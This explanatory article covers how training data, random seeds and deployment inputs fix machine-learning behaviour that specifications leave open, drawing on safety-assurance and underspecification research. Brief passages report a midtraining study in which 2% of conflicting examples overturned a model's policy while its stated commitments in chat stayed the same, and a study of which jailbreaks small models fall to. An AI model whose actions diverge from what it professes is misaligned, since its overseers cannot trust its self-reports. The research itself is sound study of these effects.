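# How training data and deployment inputs shape AI behaviour beyond the written specification

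## What does a specification leave for the data to decide?

In machine learning, a computer derives most of a program's behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Developers still write specifications, which are written statements, formal or in plain language, of what a system must or must not do, such as "stop at every stop sign" or "never reveal a customer's address". A specification determines only part of the system's behaviour. The rest comes from the training data, which is everything the developers used to train the system, and from the deployment inputs, which are whatever the finished system receives in use, such as sensor readings, typed questions and documents. An argument that a system is safe because it meets its specification therefore usually relies on undocumented facts about the data and inputs.

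### Training and use

Most current systems are neural networks. A neural network performs a long sequence of simple arithmetic operations on its input, and the numbers that enter into those operations, called weights, determine what comes out. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, separate two phases in a network's life. In the learning phase an algorithm adjusts the weights to bring the network's outputs as close as it can to the desired ones. In the inference phase the weights stay frozen, and the network turns each new input, say a camera image, into an estimate. In symbols:

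$$w = \mathrm{Train}(a, D, s) \qquad\qquad y = h_w(x)$$

Here $a$ is the architecture (how many layers the network has and how they connect), $D$ is the training data, and $s$ is the random seed, a number that fixes the random elements of training, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. Training produces the weights $w$. The trained network is a function $h_w$ of an input $x$. A language model usually adds another random step by drawing each word from a probability distribution that $h_w$ returns.

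The specification appears in neither formula. It affects the network only when people choose the data with it in mind, test the result against it, or feed its text to the network as training data or input. *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae, 2019) lists what a developer has to record to repeat a training run. The list includes the network's structure, the training data, the starting weights, the learning rate, the random seeds and similar settings, but no description of what the network is supposed to do.

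Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, give the standard account of supervised learning, in which every example comes with its right answer. The training set consists of pairs $(x_1, y_1), \dots, (x_n, y_n)$. Developers assume that some unknown function $f$ produced each answer from its input, and training searches for a function $h$ that approximates $f$. It does this by reducing a loss, a number that measures how far the outputs of $h$ are from the answers in the set. Developers want $h$ to generalise, meaning to give good outputs on inputs outside the set, but the training loss does not measure that. A single frame from an HD camera is a list of over six million numbers. Any training set covers a tiny fraction of the possible frames, and $h$ can behave in many different ways on the rest without raising the loss.

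Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are trained in several stages. Pretraining sets the model's weights by having it predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of documents. Some developers then add midtraining, which uses further documents on subjects chosen to influence later behaviour. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller and narrower dataset, often sample conversations containing the kind of reply the developers want. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, a person, another model or an automatic check scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. All of this material, including the scores, is training data. A system prompt, which is text that a developer or operator places before the user's messages, is not training data, because it can change a reply a great deal without changing the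 weights.

### What a safety claim takes for granted

Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, writes a safety requirement as a contract:

$$\forall i \in I:\; A(i) \Rightarrow G(i, M(i))$$

A safety claim can take this form: for every input $i$ in the set $I$ of possible inputs, if $i$ satisfies the assumptions $A$, then the system's output $M(i)$ satisfies the guarantee $G$. Burton points out that "detect a pedestrian in the road" is too loose to serve as $G$ until someone decides what counts as a pedestrian, how far away and how hidden from view the pedestrian can be, and how many misses in a row the vehicle can tolerate. $A$ is harder to specify, because it can include only the assumptions that somebody thought of. An unwritten assumption is one that must be true for the safety claim to hold but that no requirement or document states.

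*Requirements Nobody Wrote Down* (2026), a study of a public-sector machine-learning project, uses the related idea of a tacit requirement, one that guided a team's decisions although nobody recorded it. Interviews can recover tacit requirements, but unwritten assumptions are harder to find because they may not have guided anyone's decisions.

Three kinds of unwritten assumption matter for trained systems. One concerns what the data represent. Developers treat their examples as a sample from some population of cases, the training distribution. They assume that this population resembles the one the system will meet, and that the labels mean what the specification's words mean. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, in *Sufficiency of training data*, give the example of a dataset of German road signs for a system that will drive on UK roads. Problems with labels are harder to see. Shahbeigi and Hawkins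 (2025), in *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, cite an experiment in which people labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart, and were on average only 81% consistent with themselves. A word in the specification, such as "pedestrian", affects the weights only through labelling of this kind.

A specification also depends on assumptions about which inputs will arrive. Nobody can prove that a realistic system meets Burton's contract for every input, so the working criterion is a rate. Among the inputs that satisfy $A$, weighted by how often each occurs in the operating domain (the range of conditions in which the system has to work), some minimum share must also satisfy $G$. Suppose a detector fails on 1% of inputs in dry weather and 10% in rain, and the limit is 5%. If it rains 30% of the time, the failure rate is 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 ×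 10% = 3.7%, and the detector passes. If it rains 60% of the time, the rate is 6.4%, and the same detector with the same weights fails. Burton concedes that for something as complex as automated driving, nobody can characterise the true distribution of inputs perfectly. Every measured failure rate therefore includes a guess about how often each condition will occur.

Finally, there are assumptions about how the model acts in cases the specification doesn't cover. Paterson and colleagues derive requirements for a stop-sign detector, one of which is that it correctly detect any stop sign on the vehicle's path in 95% of frames where a sign exists within 80 metres. If that figure is an average over all frames, a detector can meet it by finding nineteen out of twenty signs in every frame and always missing the twentieth, provided the signs appear for equally long. Anyone who accepts the detector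 because it meets the 95% figure is assuming that its misses will be spread across different signs. Burton lists a cap on successive errors among the guarantees one might demand, and a cap would rule out this failure, but nobody knows how many others would remain.

### Training data as low-level requirements

One response is that the data contains the requirements that seem to be missing. Banks and Ashmore (2019), in *Requirements Assurance in Machine Learning*, make this case by comparison with ordinary safety software. Engineers of such software use high-level requirements, which set out what the design has to do, and low-level requirements, which set out how to implement it. The low-level requirements, often written in pseudo-code or formulae, are detailed enough for a programmer to turn them into code without interpreting anything.

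A machine-learning project has high-level requirements for behaviour, but nobody writes the low-level ones. Banks and Ashmore remark that if somebody could detail the exact behaviour, machine learning would arguably be the wrong tool for a safety application. The training data, combined with the learning algorithm and the network's structure, determine the behaviour, so Banks and Ashmore propose treating the data as an abstract form of the low-level requirements. On this view, an assurance engineer should examine a dataset as seriously as a requirements document.

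What hangs on this becomes clearer from the "4+1" principles, which Hawkins, Habli and Kelly (2013), in *The Principles of Software Safety Assurance*, distilled from safety standards across several industries:

- Principle 1: engineers define safety requirements that address the software's contribution to hazards in the whole system.
- Principle 2: they preserve the intent of those requirements while breaking them down into finer ones.
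- Principle 3: the software satisfies the requirements.
- Principle 4: engineers identify and mitigate hazardous behaviour of the software, including behaviour that design decisions or errors introduced.
- Principle 4+1: confidence in all of the above is in proportion to the software's contribution to risk.

Hawkins and colleagues illustrate the need to preserve intent with Lufthansa Flight 2904, an Airbus A320 that left the runway at Warsaw on 14 September 1993, killing two of the 70 people aboard. The high-level requirement, not to deploy the spoilers or thrust reversers until the aircraft is on the ground, was sound. In simplified form, the software released the spoilers only if each main landing gear carried more than 12 tons or the wheels were turning faster than 72 knots, and it released the thrust reversers only on the weight condition. The pilots landed banked to the right to counter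 an expected crosswind, but the wind was a tailwind, and only one gear took weight. The wheel on the ground hydroplaned on the wet runway and did not spin up. Neither condition was met in time, so the software, as specified, delayed the spoilers and thrust reversers even though the aircraft had touched down.

Banks and Ashmore judge that current practice in machine learning can adequately satisfy only principles 1 and 4+1. The intent of higher-level requirements is lost because nobody can write the exact behaviour into low-level ones. For the same reason, verification has nothing exact to check the network against, and nobody can predict the behaviour well enough to look for hazards in it. They add that monitors and fallback controls around the network might help, but could also cancel the benefit of using machine learning. It is a little odd that they think principle 4+1 can be satisfied,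 since proportionate confidence is hard to establish when three of the four principles it should cover are in doubt.

Their own proposal addresses principle 2. DO-178C, a central standard for aircraft software, lists seven properties that low-level requirements should have. Banks and Ashmore translate these properties into nine areas in which developers need confidence in their training data.

| The training data... | Property of low-level requirements it stands in for | What it involves for a landing detector |
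|---|---|---|
| relate to the intent of the high-level requirements | traceable; algorithmically correct | artificial landings have to match how the drone behaves |
| contain no bias | algorithmically correct | the weather on collection days can skew the set |
| are sufficient | compliant with high-level requirements | gaps in the weather may mean limits on flying |
| are syntactically and semantically correct | accurate and consistent; algorithmically correct | ranges and formats are right and no attacker has altered samples |
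| address normal and robustness behaviours | compliant with high-level requirements | the set includes landings with a failed sensor |
| are self-consistent | accurate and consistent | like signals do not carry unlike labels |
| conform to standards | conforming to standards | as for ordinary software |
| are compatible with the target computer | compatible with the target computer | as for ordinary software |
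| are verifiable | verifiable | as for ordinary software, though direct verification may be impossible |

Each of the seven old properties corresponds to at least one of the nine areas. Banks and Ashmore take this to suggest that the nine are necessary, though they allow that they may not be sufficient. The inference seems weak. The correspondence shows that nothing on the old list was lost in translation, but engineers wrote that list for text a person can read line by line, and a dataset may need properties that such text does not.

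### A smooth landing in the wet

In Banks and Ashmore's fictional example, a medium-sized drone has to detect that it has landed on an unprepared strip. Aircraft usually do this with a switch on the undercarriage that responds when the wheels take weight, but Banks and Ashmore rule that out for rough ground. Their drone instead uses a neural network as its landing detector. The network receives vertical and horizontal acceleration from the inertial navigation system, height from a laser altimeter and airspeed from the air data computer, and it returns one of four labels: in the air, on approach, landing or landed. That is practically the whole high-level requirement. It contains no height threshold and no formula for a jolt, so these have to come from the data.

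The data come from a light aircraft landing on various surfaces in various conditions. Such flights cost money, and few if any would involve deliberate system failures. So the developers use a generative model to produce artificial samples resembling the recordings, and train on both. This can amplify any bias in the recorded landings.

A very smooth landing in wet conditions can produce sensor readings much like those of steady flight. In an ordinary touchdown, the height reading drops to zero and the accelerometers register a bump. In this case, spurious reflections can make the laser altimeter read high, and the touchdown is so gentle that both accelerations stay low. Airspeed does little to distinguish the two, because at touchdown it is still close to what it was a few seconds earlier in the air. The example is labelled "landing", but the same dataset may contain examples with almost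 the same four numbers labelled "in the air".

Because a function returns one output per input, no setting of the weights can get two examples right if their inputs are identical but their labels differ. Training will settle on the more common label or split the probability between them. If the inputs are nearly identical, the network can tell the examples apart only by relying on tiny differences, which sensor noise will mask. Collecting more landings of the same sort does not help. Banks and Ashmore suggest looking for what distinguishes the conflicting cases and perhaps redesigning the system with an extra sensor, so that the network's inputs differ between the two situations.

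Their treatment of sensor failure would miss this case. They consider it reasonable to train for one failed input at a time, such as a height reading of 100 feet while everything else indicates a landing, but unreasonable to train for three at once. In the smooth wet landing, only the altimeter is wrong, but the accelerometers provide no useful information even though they work perfectly. Counting failed sensors therefore makes the situation look easier than it is.

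The parallel with Warsaw is close, since there too the surface was wet and the touchdown did not produce the expected signals. The difference is that the A320's rule, though inadequate, was written down, so an engineer could read the words about *each* main landing gear and ask what happens in a banked landing. *The importance of intent*, a University of York blog post by Ashmore, does this for a simplified "on the ground" rule. A damaged switch breaks one version of the rule, and crosswinds and aquaplaning wheels cause trouble for the next. Ashmore recommends checking how each of these cases figures in the training data and the tests. This is good advice and a fair reason to treat data as requirements, but it still depends on someone thinking of rain, because a dataset without wet landings has no faulty line for a reviewer to notice.

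### Test data as requirements, training data as design

Kuwajima and colleagues, at the Japanese car-parts maker DENSO, instead treat the test data, the examples that developers keep out of training and use to score the result, as the requirements specification. They consider the training data part of the design, because engineers can design the data that produce the weights but not the weights themselves.

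Kuwajima and colleagues criticise the ordinary practice of collecting one pool of data and splitting it into training and test sets, because the two sets then resemble each other by construction, while their resemblance to the data the system will receive in operation is either unknown or implicitly assumed. They would have the developer and the customer agree on the test data at the outset, from a description of the expected environment. Their sample specification for a vision system has 40% fine days, 30% fine nights, 20% rainy days and 10% rainy nights, with required performance for each. On a fine day the network must recognise 90% of pedestrians but only 80% of vehicles, since there are many pedestrians about and they take priority. On a fine night it must recognise 85% of both.

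This has one clear advantage. A product should be able to fail a requirement, and a network can fail a separately specified test set. In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, a study of the main functional-safety standard for road vehicles, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) observe that a trained model is "correct by construction" with respect to its training set, up to the limits of the model and the algorithm, so agreement with the training set is weak evidence of anything. The four percentages also make an assumption about inputs explicit, so that people can dispute it. But test data do not set the network's weights, so training still determines how it behaves on inputs between the test examples.

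Banks and Ashmore describe where the behaviour originates, while Kuwajima and colleagues propose how a customer should decide whether to accept it. They largely agree on the origin, since Kuwajima and colleagues also write that a model's preconditions are implicit in its training data. Practice with language models has moved towards the DENSO arrangement. According to *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026), teams increasingly encode requirements as reference datasets, scoring rubrics and pass thresholds, which they run throughout the system's life.

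Dmitriev and colleagues treat the trained network itself as the low-level requirements. It consists of simple arithmetic, so a programmer can write code from it directly. The main advantage is that this avoids a regulatory problem in software of low criticality. DO-178C requires developers to trace individual weights to the functions they serve, which Dmitriev and colleagues consider practically impossible. But the standard sets no objectives for low-level requirements in Level D software, the second-lowest of its five levels of criticality, so the weights don't have to be traced there.

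Shahbeigi and Hawkins also report a 2018 proposal by Aravantinos and Diehl to replace low-level requirements with the training datasets, network architecture and learning configuration. Of the four proposals, this one is closest to the formula for training, but Shahbeigi and Hawkins think it needs more detail before anyone can judge it.

Aviation regulators have accepted the premise without choosing among these schemes. EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety agency, wrote in a paper for a September 2026 conference of civil aviation authorities that a model's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process" behind it. SAE International and EUROCAE's draft standard, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), addresses this by admitting only supervised networks whose weights stay fixed in service and keeping them out of the most critical functions.

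### Which regularity did anyone intend?

All the versions that replace requirements with data face the same objection. A written requirement picks out a property and leaves everything else free, but nothing in a dataset marks which of its properties its makers wanted. If every cow in a set of photographs stands on grass, "label the cows" and "label the grass" fit the set equally well. Ashmore and colleagues mention this sort of correlation, between animal and background, as one way a dataset can be incomplete. *Causal Models in Requirement Specifications for Machine Learning* (2025) makes the general point that a learning algorithm typically cannot infer causes from data alone, and that assumptions about the operating context often enter unstated through the choice of training set.

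Banks and Ashmore could reply that correlated backgrounds are a matter of bias or insufficiency, two of their nine areas, and can be corrected by adding photographs of cows on beaches. This works for every regularity that someone has thought to check. But a reviewer who objects to the grass backgrounds already knows, from a source other than the photographs, that the label refers to the animal, and the training algorithm has no such source.

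A written specification is not obviously better than a training set. Salay and colleagues call a training set used in place of a specification "necessarily incomplete", but they grant that it may be impossible to fully specify how to recognise a pedestrian by any means. Such human categories seem to need examples as well as rules. Salay and colleagues recommend partial specifications, such as a rule that no pedestrian is over nine feet tall, which developers can use to filter out false detections. This rule covers very little of what a pedestrian is, but its intent is clear.

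Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, built a case in which two motives fit the same examples exactly. A language model acts as a dispatcher. It reads descriptions of five ships and a trade route, then picks a ship either to maximise profit (a policy called Coin) or to comply with a seven-clause Charter. The researchers midtrained copies of GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens (words or pieces of words), with documents about dispatchers who follow either Coin or Charter. They then fine-tuned the copies on 8,192 examples in which both policies always favour the same ship. The examples are sound as requirements, but either policy satisfies them all. On new cases where the policies diverge, the copy with Charter documents made the Charter choice 90% of the time, and the copy with Coin documents made the profitable choice 92% of the time.

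When the researchers replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2%, with examples that favoured the opposite policy, Charter choices fell from 90% to 13% in the Charter-trained copy, and Coin choices fell from 92% to 46% in the other. This makes it hard to argue that data are the specification on the grounds that the midtraining documents are data too and settled the question. Training data has no order of precedence and no person to ask when examples conflict, whereas a requirements document usually has one or the other. Developers therefore learn how the conflict was resolved by testing the model afterwards. Talking to the model would not have revealed the change, since the Charter-trained copy continued to endorse the Charter in chat at roughly the same rate.

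Clauses that appeared only in the midtraining documents had a limited effect. In a further test, the fine-tuning examples clearly favoured the Charter but covered only five of its seven clauses. GLM-4.5-Air complied with the other two 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a copy whose midtraining had nothing to do with the Charter. For a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, the figures were 37% and 26%. The setting is artificial, the fine-tuning was light, and Baines and colleagues caution that their methods may not match what the leading companies do. Still, compliance about half the time is too unreliable for a clause to work like a low-level requirement given to a programmer.

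Even a complete inventory of the training data, including the proportions of each part, would not determine exactly which model training produces. Salay and colleagues note that training can produce different results from the same training set.

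## Why can the same training data produce models that behave differently?

A neural network usually has many settings of its weights that fit the training data about equally well. Which one training produces depends on the weights' starting values and how the algorithm updated them.

### How gradient descent picks a solution

Almost every neural network learns by some version of gradient descent. The algorithm starts from arbitrary weights, usually small random numbers. It runs a batch of training examples through the network and computes the loss, then calculates for each weight how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly and the others stayed the same. These rates together form the gradient, written $\nabla L(w)$. The algorithm moves each weight a little way in the direction that lowers the loss, takes the next batch, and repeats:

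$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\nabla L(w)$$

The learning rate $\eta$ controls the step size. If the loss is squared error, the gradient is zero once the network fits every example, so the weights stay at whatever values they have reached.

A model with two weights is enough to show what can go wrong. Suppose two thermometers hang side by side, and the model has to report the room's temperature from their readings $x_1$ and $x_2$ as $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. In training the two readings are always equal, and the target equals both. On the example (1, 1), with target 1, the loss is

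$$L(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}(w_1 + w_2 - 1)^2$$

Any two weights that add up to 1 fit this example perfectly, along with every other example of the kind. The gradient has the same value, $w_1 + w_2 - 1$, for both weights, so each step changes both by the same amount. With a learning rate of 0.1, two runs from different starting points go like this:

| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0) | (0.8, −0.4) |
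| After 1 step | (0.1, 0.1) | (0.86, −0.34) |
| After 2 steps | (0.18, 0.18) | (0.908, −0.292) |
| End | (0.5, 0.5) | (1.1, −0.1) |
| Output on (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Output on (1, 0) | 0.5 | 1.1 |

The difference between the two weights stays at 0 throughout run A and at 1.2 throughout run B. The models agree as long as both thermometers work. If the second thermometer fails and reads 0 while the room is at 1, model A predicts 0.5 and model B predicts 1.1, so B is closer to the true temperature. If the first one fails instead, A predicts 0.5 and B predicts −0.1, so A is closer. Training on ten thousand more readings from the working pair would not change either model.

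Linear models trained on the same data can end up with different weights if they start from different ones. *Neural Network Approximation* (2020) describes a component of the starting weights that the data don't affect and that gradient descent leaves unchanged. *Stochastic Gradient/Mirror Descent* (2018) proves that when a linear model has more weights than examples and the steps are small enough, the algorithm ends at the perfect fit nearest to its starting point. *Predictive Model Degrees of Freedom in Linear Regression* (2021) adds that every perfect fit can be reached from some starting point.

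The way a programmer writes the model can also affect which weights training produces. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) compares ordinary weights with weights written as squares, $w_i = u_i^2$, where training adjusts the $u_i$. The loss for any given $w$ is the same, but training takes a different path. In the thermometer example, ordinary training from (0.4, 0.1) adds 0.25 to each weight and ends at (0.65, 0.35). In the squared version, each step multiplies $u_1$ and $u_2$ by the same factor, so $w_1$ stays four times as large as $w_2$ and training ends at (0.8, 0.2).

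Deep networks are not linear in their weights, and nobody has a formula as simple as the one for linear models to predict which weights training will produce. Some differences in weights don't affect behaviour. For example, swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, changes the weights but not the outputs. The differences that matter change outputs on inputs the training data did not cover.

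### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, argued that this is a major reason why models with good test scores disappoint in use. They start from the risk of a predictor $f$, its average loss over the training distribution $P$:

$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(X), Y)]$$

Developers estimate the risk on held-out data, which are examples from the same distribution that they didn't use for training. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be all the predictors the architecture can express, and let $\mathcal{F}^*$ be the ones the training procedure could return that all have about the same, nearly optimal risk. The procedure is underspecified if $\mathcal{F}^*$ contains many predictors. This does harm when those predictors behave differently on inputs that are rare or absent under $P$. Underspecification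 in this sense is a property of the training procedure, so a project with a thorough requirements document can still have it.

D'Amour and colleagues give an example that doesn't involve a neural network. Early in an epidemic, infections grow exponentially at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, where $\beta$ is the rate of transmission and $D$ is the number of days a person stays infectious. Case counts from those weeks determine the growth rate but not $\beta$ and $D$ individually. For example, growth is 0.1 a day both when $\beta = 0.2$ and $D = 10$ and when $\beta = 0.6$ and $D = 2$. But in the standard model, about 15% of the population is infected at the peak of the first epidemic, and about 1.5% at the peak of the second. When the researchers fitted such a model by gradient descent, the forecast depended on the starting value of $D$.

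Polygenic risk scores show how models built from the same data can behave differently. A score adds up the small effects of many genetic variants. People nearly always inherit some of these variants together, so researchers pick one to represent each cluster. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 scores for eye pressure with different picks, using data from mostly British volunteers. The scores performed about equally well on held-out British volunteers, but their performance varied far more on non-British volunteers. A score's rank in the first group only weakly predicted its rank in the second (a correlation of 0.135).

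For deep networks, the researchers trained the same model repeatedly, changing only the random seed or a similarly minor choice. They confirmed that the held-out scores were nearly equal, then ran stress tests, which use inputs designed to probe one expected behaviour.

| Model | What varied | Held-out result | Stress test | Result under stress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, a photo classifier | seed, 50 runs | 75.9% correct, standard deviation 0.1 points | pixelated photos | 19.7% correct, standard deviation 2.4 points |
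| BiT, a larger photo classifier | fine-tuning seed and starting weights, 30 runs | 86.2% correct, standard deviation 0.1 points | photos with altered contrast | 46.2% correct, standard deviation 1.9 points |
| BERT, rating how similar two sentences are | 5 pretraining seeds × 20 fine-tuning seeds | correlation with human ratings of 0.87 to 0.90 | link between gender and profession | correlation with job statistics of 0.3 to 0.7 |
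| BERT, working out whom a pronoun refers to | as above | 96.0% to 96.5% correct | link between gender and profession | correlation with job statistics of 0.26 to 0.51 |

Most of the photo classifiers' loss of accuracy was common to all the runs. Pixelation lowered the average ResNet-50's accuracy by 56 points, and results varied by a few points around that average depending on the seed. That spread was still more than twenty times as large as on ordinary photos. Models with similar scores under stress can also behave differently. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings, the ResNet-50 models' accuracies had a standard deviation of only 0.2 points, but two models typically gave different labels to 51% of the images. They disagreed on about 25% of ordinary photographs of the same kinds of object.

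I find the BERT results more striking than the vision results only because it was so hard to tell from the held-out score how the models' behaviour would differ.

The correlation between a model's accuracy and its reliance on gender was 0.21 for sentence similarity and 0.08 for pronouns. A model could therefore be accurate without relying on the stereotype, but picking the most accurate of the hundred models would not have avoided it.

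The medical evidence is mixed. Ten retinal-scan models that differed only in their starting weights for fine-tuning varied more on a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test set. Two of them were similarly calibrated on the four familiar camera types but not on the fifth, where one model's stated confidence matched its accuracy better than the other's. The evidence from ten models that classify skin conditions is weaker. The variation between them was hard to explain by chance for only one of the four skin types tested ($p = 0.03$), and across four tests, chance alone would produce at least one result that strong about one time in nine.

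D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 versions of a model that predicts acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead from hospital records. They used five random seeds and three kinds of recurrent unit, the component that carries information from one time step to the next. The versions scored between 34.6 and 36.6 on a precision-recall measure. Hospitals often test closely watched patients at unusual hours, so the timing of a blood test can help predict a patient's risk even though it doesn't measure kidney function. When the researchers shifted the time of day in the records and removed blood tests not needed for the diagnosis, the scores fell and varied more between versions. Two versions that differed only in seed changed their decisions mostly for different patients and at different times.

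### Seeds and runs in language models

The BERT models had 340 million parameters, or weights, and predate ChatGPT. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, give a sharper example of two rules that fit the same training data equally well. They trained small language models to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" One rule that fits such examples is to move the main verb's auxiliary to the front, and another is to move the first auxiliary. The rules give different results for "The dog that can bark will run", which the second turns into "Can the dog that bark will run?"

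Every training question fit both rules, but other sentences in the data favoured one or the other. When 90% of those sentences favoured the correct rule, most of 80 six-layer models scored 100% on sentences where the two rules give different answers, but some scored 0%. Even when all of those sentences favoured the correct rule, some runs still produced models that followed the wrong one. With the data held fixed, the random seed determined which rule a model learned, whereas in the shipping experiment by Baines and colleagues, midtraining documents settled a similar ambiguity between Coin and Charter.

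Random differences between training runs can also determine whether a model learns a skill at all. Zhao and colleagues reset the top of a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters in 80 different ways and retrained each version on news mixed with 10% multiple-choice questions. Their training losses formed a single smooth cluster, but one group of models scored near zero because they never learned the answer format, while the rest scored at or above 25%, the level of guessing. A model three times the size learned the format every time. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in the Pythia models. Some of the smallest never learned to continue a repeated sequence, but the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned to do so with all ten random seeds.

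Making models larger seems to improve their skills more than it settles which rule they learn when the training data fits more than one equally well. Zhao and colleagues' three-layer models clustered around 70% on the grammar test because they followed neither rule consistently. Their six-layer models each followed one rule consistently, but not all the same one. These models are tiny, so the contrast is weak evidence at best.

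There is also evidence of stability. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025) examined 50 pretraining runs of models with up to 410 million parameters and found training highly consistent across random seeds, apart from some outlier runs. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the probabilities that such models assign to the next word. The predictions of larger models from different seeds became more similar again late in training, while those of smaller models never did. The models agreed more on frequent words and function words such as "the" than on rare words and words that carry content. An average over all words can therefore look stable even when the models differ on less common words.

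Behaviour that matters for safety also varies. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* reports how ordinary fine-tuning affects how harmful a model's answers are.

In the most extreme case in this 2025 paper, a Llama model with a billion parameters ended with a harmfulness score of 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed. Whatever the seed, every fine-tuned model was more harmful than the original. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) reports results from 150 small models. Which harmful requests a model refused after safety training depended much more on the particular pretraining run than on the choice of pretraining data, and repeating a run with the same seed still gave a noticeably different model. Small differences in how the processors carry out the arithmetic also affect the weights, so the formula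 $w = \mathrm{Train}(a, D, s)$ is an idealisation.

In speech recognition, models that performed almost equally on held-out recordings differed widely on other speech. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, fine-tuned a two-billion-parameter speech model with six seeds on 460 hours of clear recordings. The six models' word error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on held-out recordings of the same kind, but by up to 8.57 points on Common Voice, a different collection of speech. The model with the best held-out score had the highest error rate on Common Voice. An eight-billion-parameter version showed the same pattern with three seeds, with a smaller spread of 2.66 points on Common Voice.

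Most of these models are small because pretraining a large one repeatedly is expensive. The results do not show how much two runs of a leading company's model would differ.

### When the data favour the wrong cue

Retraining with new seeds may not fix a failure that comes from the training data itself. Winkler and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, tested a melanoma detector approved as a medical device in Europe. They photographed 130 moles, 107 of them benign, with and without the violet ink that surgeons use to mark skin. The detector raised false alarms on 17 of the benign moles without ink and 58 with it. When they cropped the marked images to leave only the mole, false alarms fell to 3. The researchers suggest that ink was more common in the melanoma images used for training.

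D'Amour and colleagues call it a structural failure when a model relies on doctors' ink marks to diagnose lesions. Doctors mark the lesions that worry them, sometimes for reasons that a photograph doesn't show, so the ink helps predict the diagnosis in the training data. A model that ignored it would score worse on held-out images from the same clinics. In an underspecified problem, by contrast, the model that developers want is among the best scorers, but training does not reliably produce it.

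Researchers use "shortcut learning" for both, meaning that a model relies on a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the task is about. The cows on grass could be an example of either. If every cow is clearly visible, the animal and the background predict the label equally well. If many of the cows are distant or half hidden, a model that also uses the grass will score higher than one that uses only the animal.

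Retraining with several seeds can help to show whether a failure has a structural cause or occurs because the data left the behaviour undetermined. If the models fail in different ways, the data did not determine the behaviour. If they all fail in the same way, the cause may be structural, but models can also agree because they started from the same point. For example, every thermometer model that starts at (0, 0) answers 0.5 on the input (1, 0), although the data permit any answer. A shared architecture or initialisation scheme can produce similar agreement in larger networks, so D'Amour and colleagues think their seed experiments underestimate underspecification.

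### What narrows the choice

More data of the same kind solves neither problem. More photographs from the same clinics would strengthen the link between ink and melanoma, and more readings from two working thermometers would leave the same line of solutions. Ginjala and colleagues found that variation between seeds grew by a factor of 1.37 when they increased the training data from 100 to 460 hours of clear speech. Training for three passes over the data instead of one did not reduce the variation either.

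Varied data can greatly reduce the differences between models. Adding a single thermometer reading of (1, 0) with target 1 forces the weights to (1, 0) from any starting point. The speech experiment compared the effect of the seed with that of a deliberate change to how strongly the model compresses audio. With 460 hours of training data, the seed mattered more on 23 of 30 measures. After the researchers extended the training set to 960 hours with more varied recordings, the seed mattered more on only 6. They also tried to separate the effect of variety from that of quantity, but the results were inconclusive.

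*Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) compares several remedies for misleading cues on handwritten digits, chest X-rays and eye scans. Rebalancing repeats the rarer combinations of label and cue, such as disease and patient's sex, until the two are less closely linked. Other methods constrain the network's internal representation. One family splits it into a part for the diagnosis and a part for the cue, and adds a penalty to the loss when the parts are statistically dependent. The best models combined rebalancing with a constraint of this sort, and did better than rebalancing alone with a similar amount of computation. But these methods need a label for the cue, so someone must already have identified it.

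Constraints can also come from expert knowledge. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025) uses clinicians' expectations to constrain a model of prostate cancer risk. When underspecification is the main problem, D'Amour and colleagues expect constraints to reduce held-out accuracy little or not at all, because a suitable model is already among those that score best. In a preliminary test, a kidney model trained without the time of day scored as well as the original. Reliance on the ink is a structural failure, so removing the ink should lower the score on the old test images, which gives a team that judges by that score a reason to leave it in.

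Averaging several models is a common way to improve held-out accuracy, but it does not reliably solve this problem. The average of the two thermometer models gives 0.8 on (1, 0), which is better than one model's answer and worse than the other's. D'Amour and colleagues warn that averaging may do no better under stress than carefully choosing one model.

Stress tests make that choice possible, provided that they test the behaviour that matters. When D'Amour and colleagues tested a hundred BERT models on whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy on the main held-out set stayed between 83.4% and 84.4%, while most stress tests showed much larger differences. Results on different stress tests were mostly weakly correlated, so a model that handles misspellings may still fail on negation. A pass also applies only to the weights tested, so developers have to repeat the test after retraining.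 Variation between seeds also matters when comparing designs. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) adds it to the statistics for comparing medical-imaging models, which raises the evidence needed to claim that one design beats another.

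## Why does training on one task change behaviour on others?

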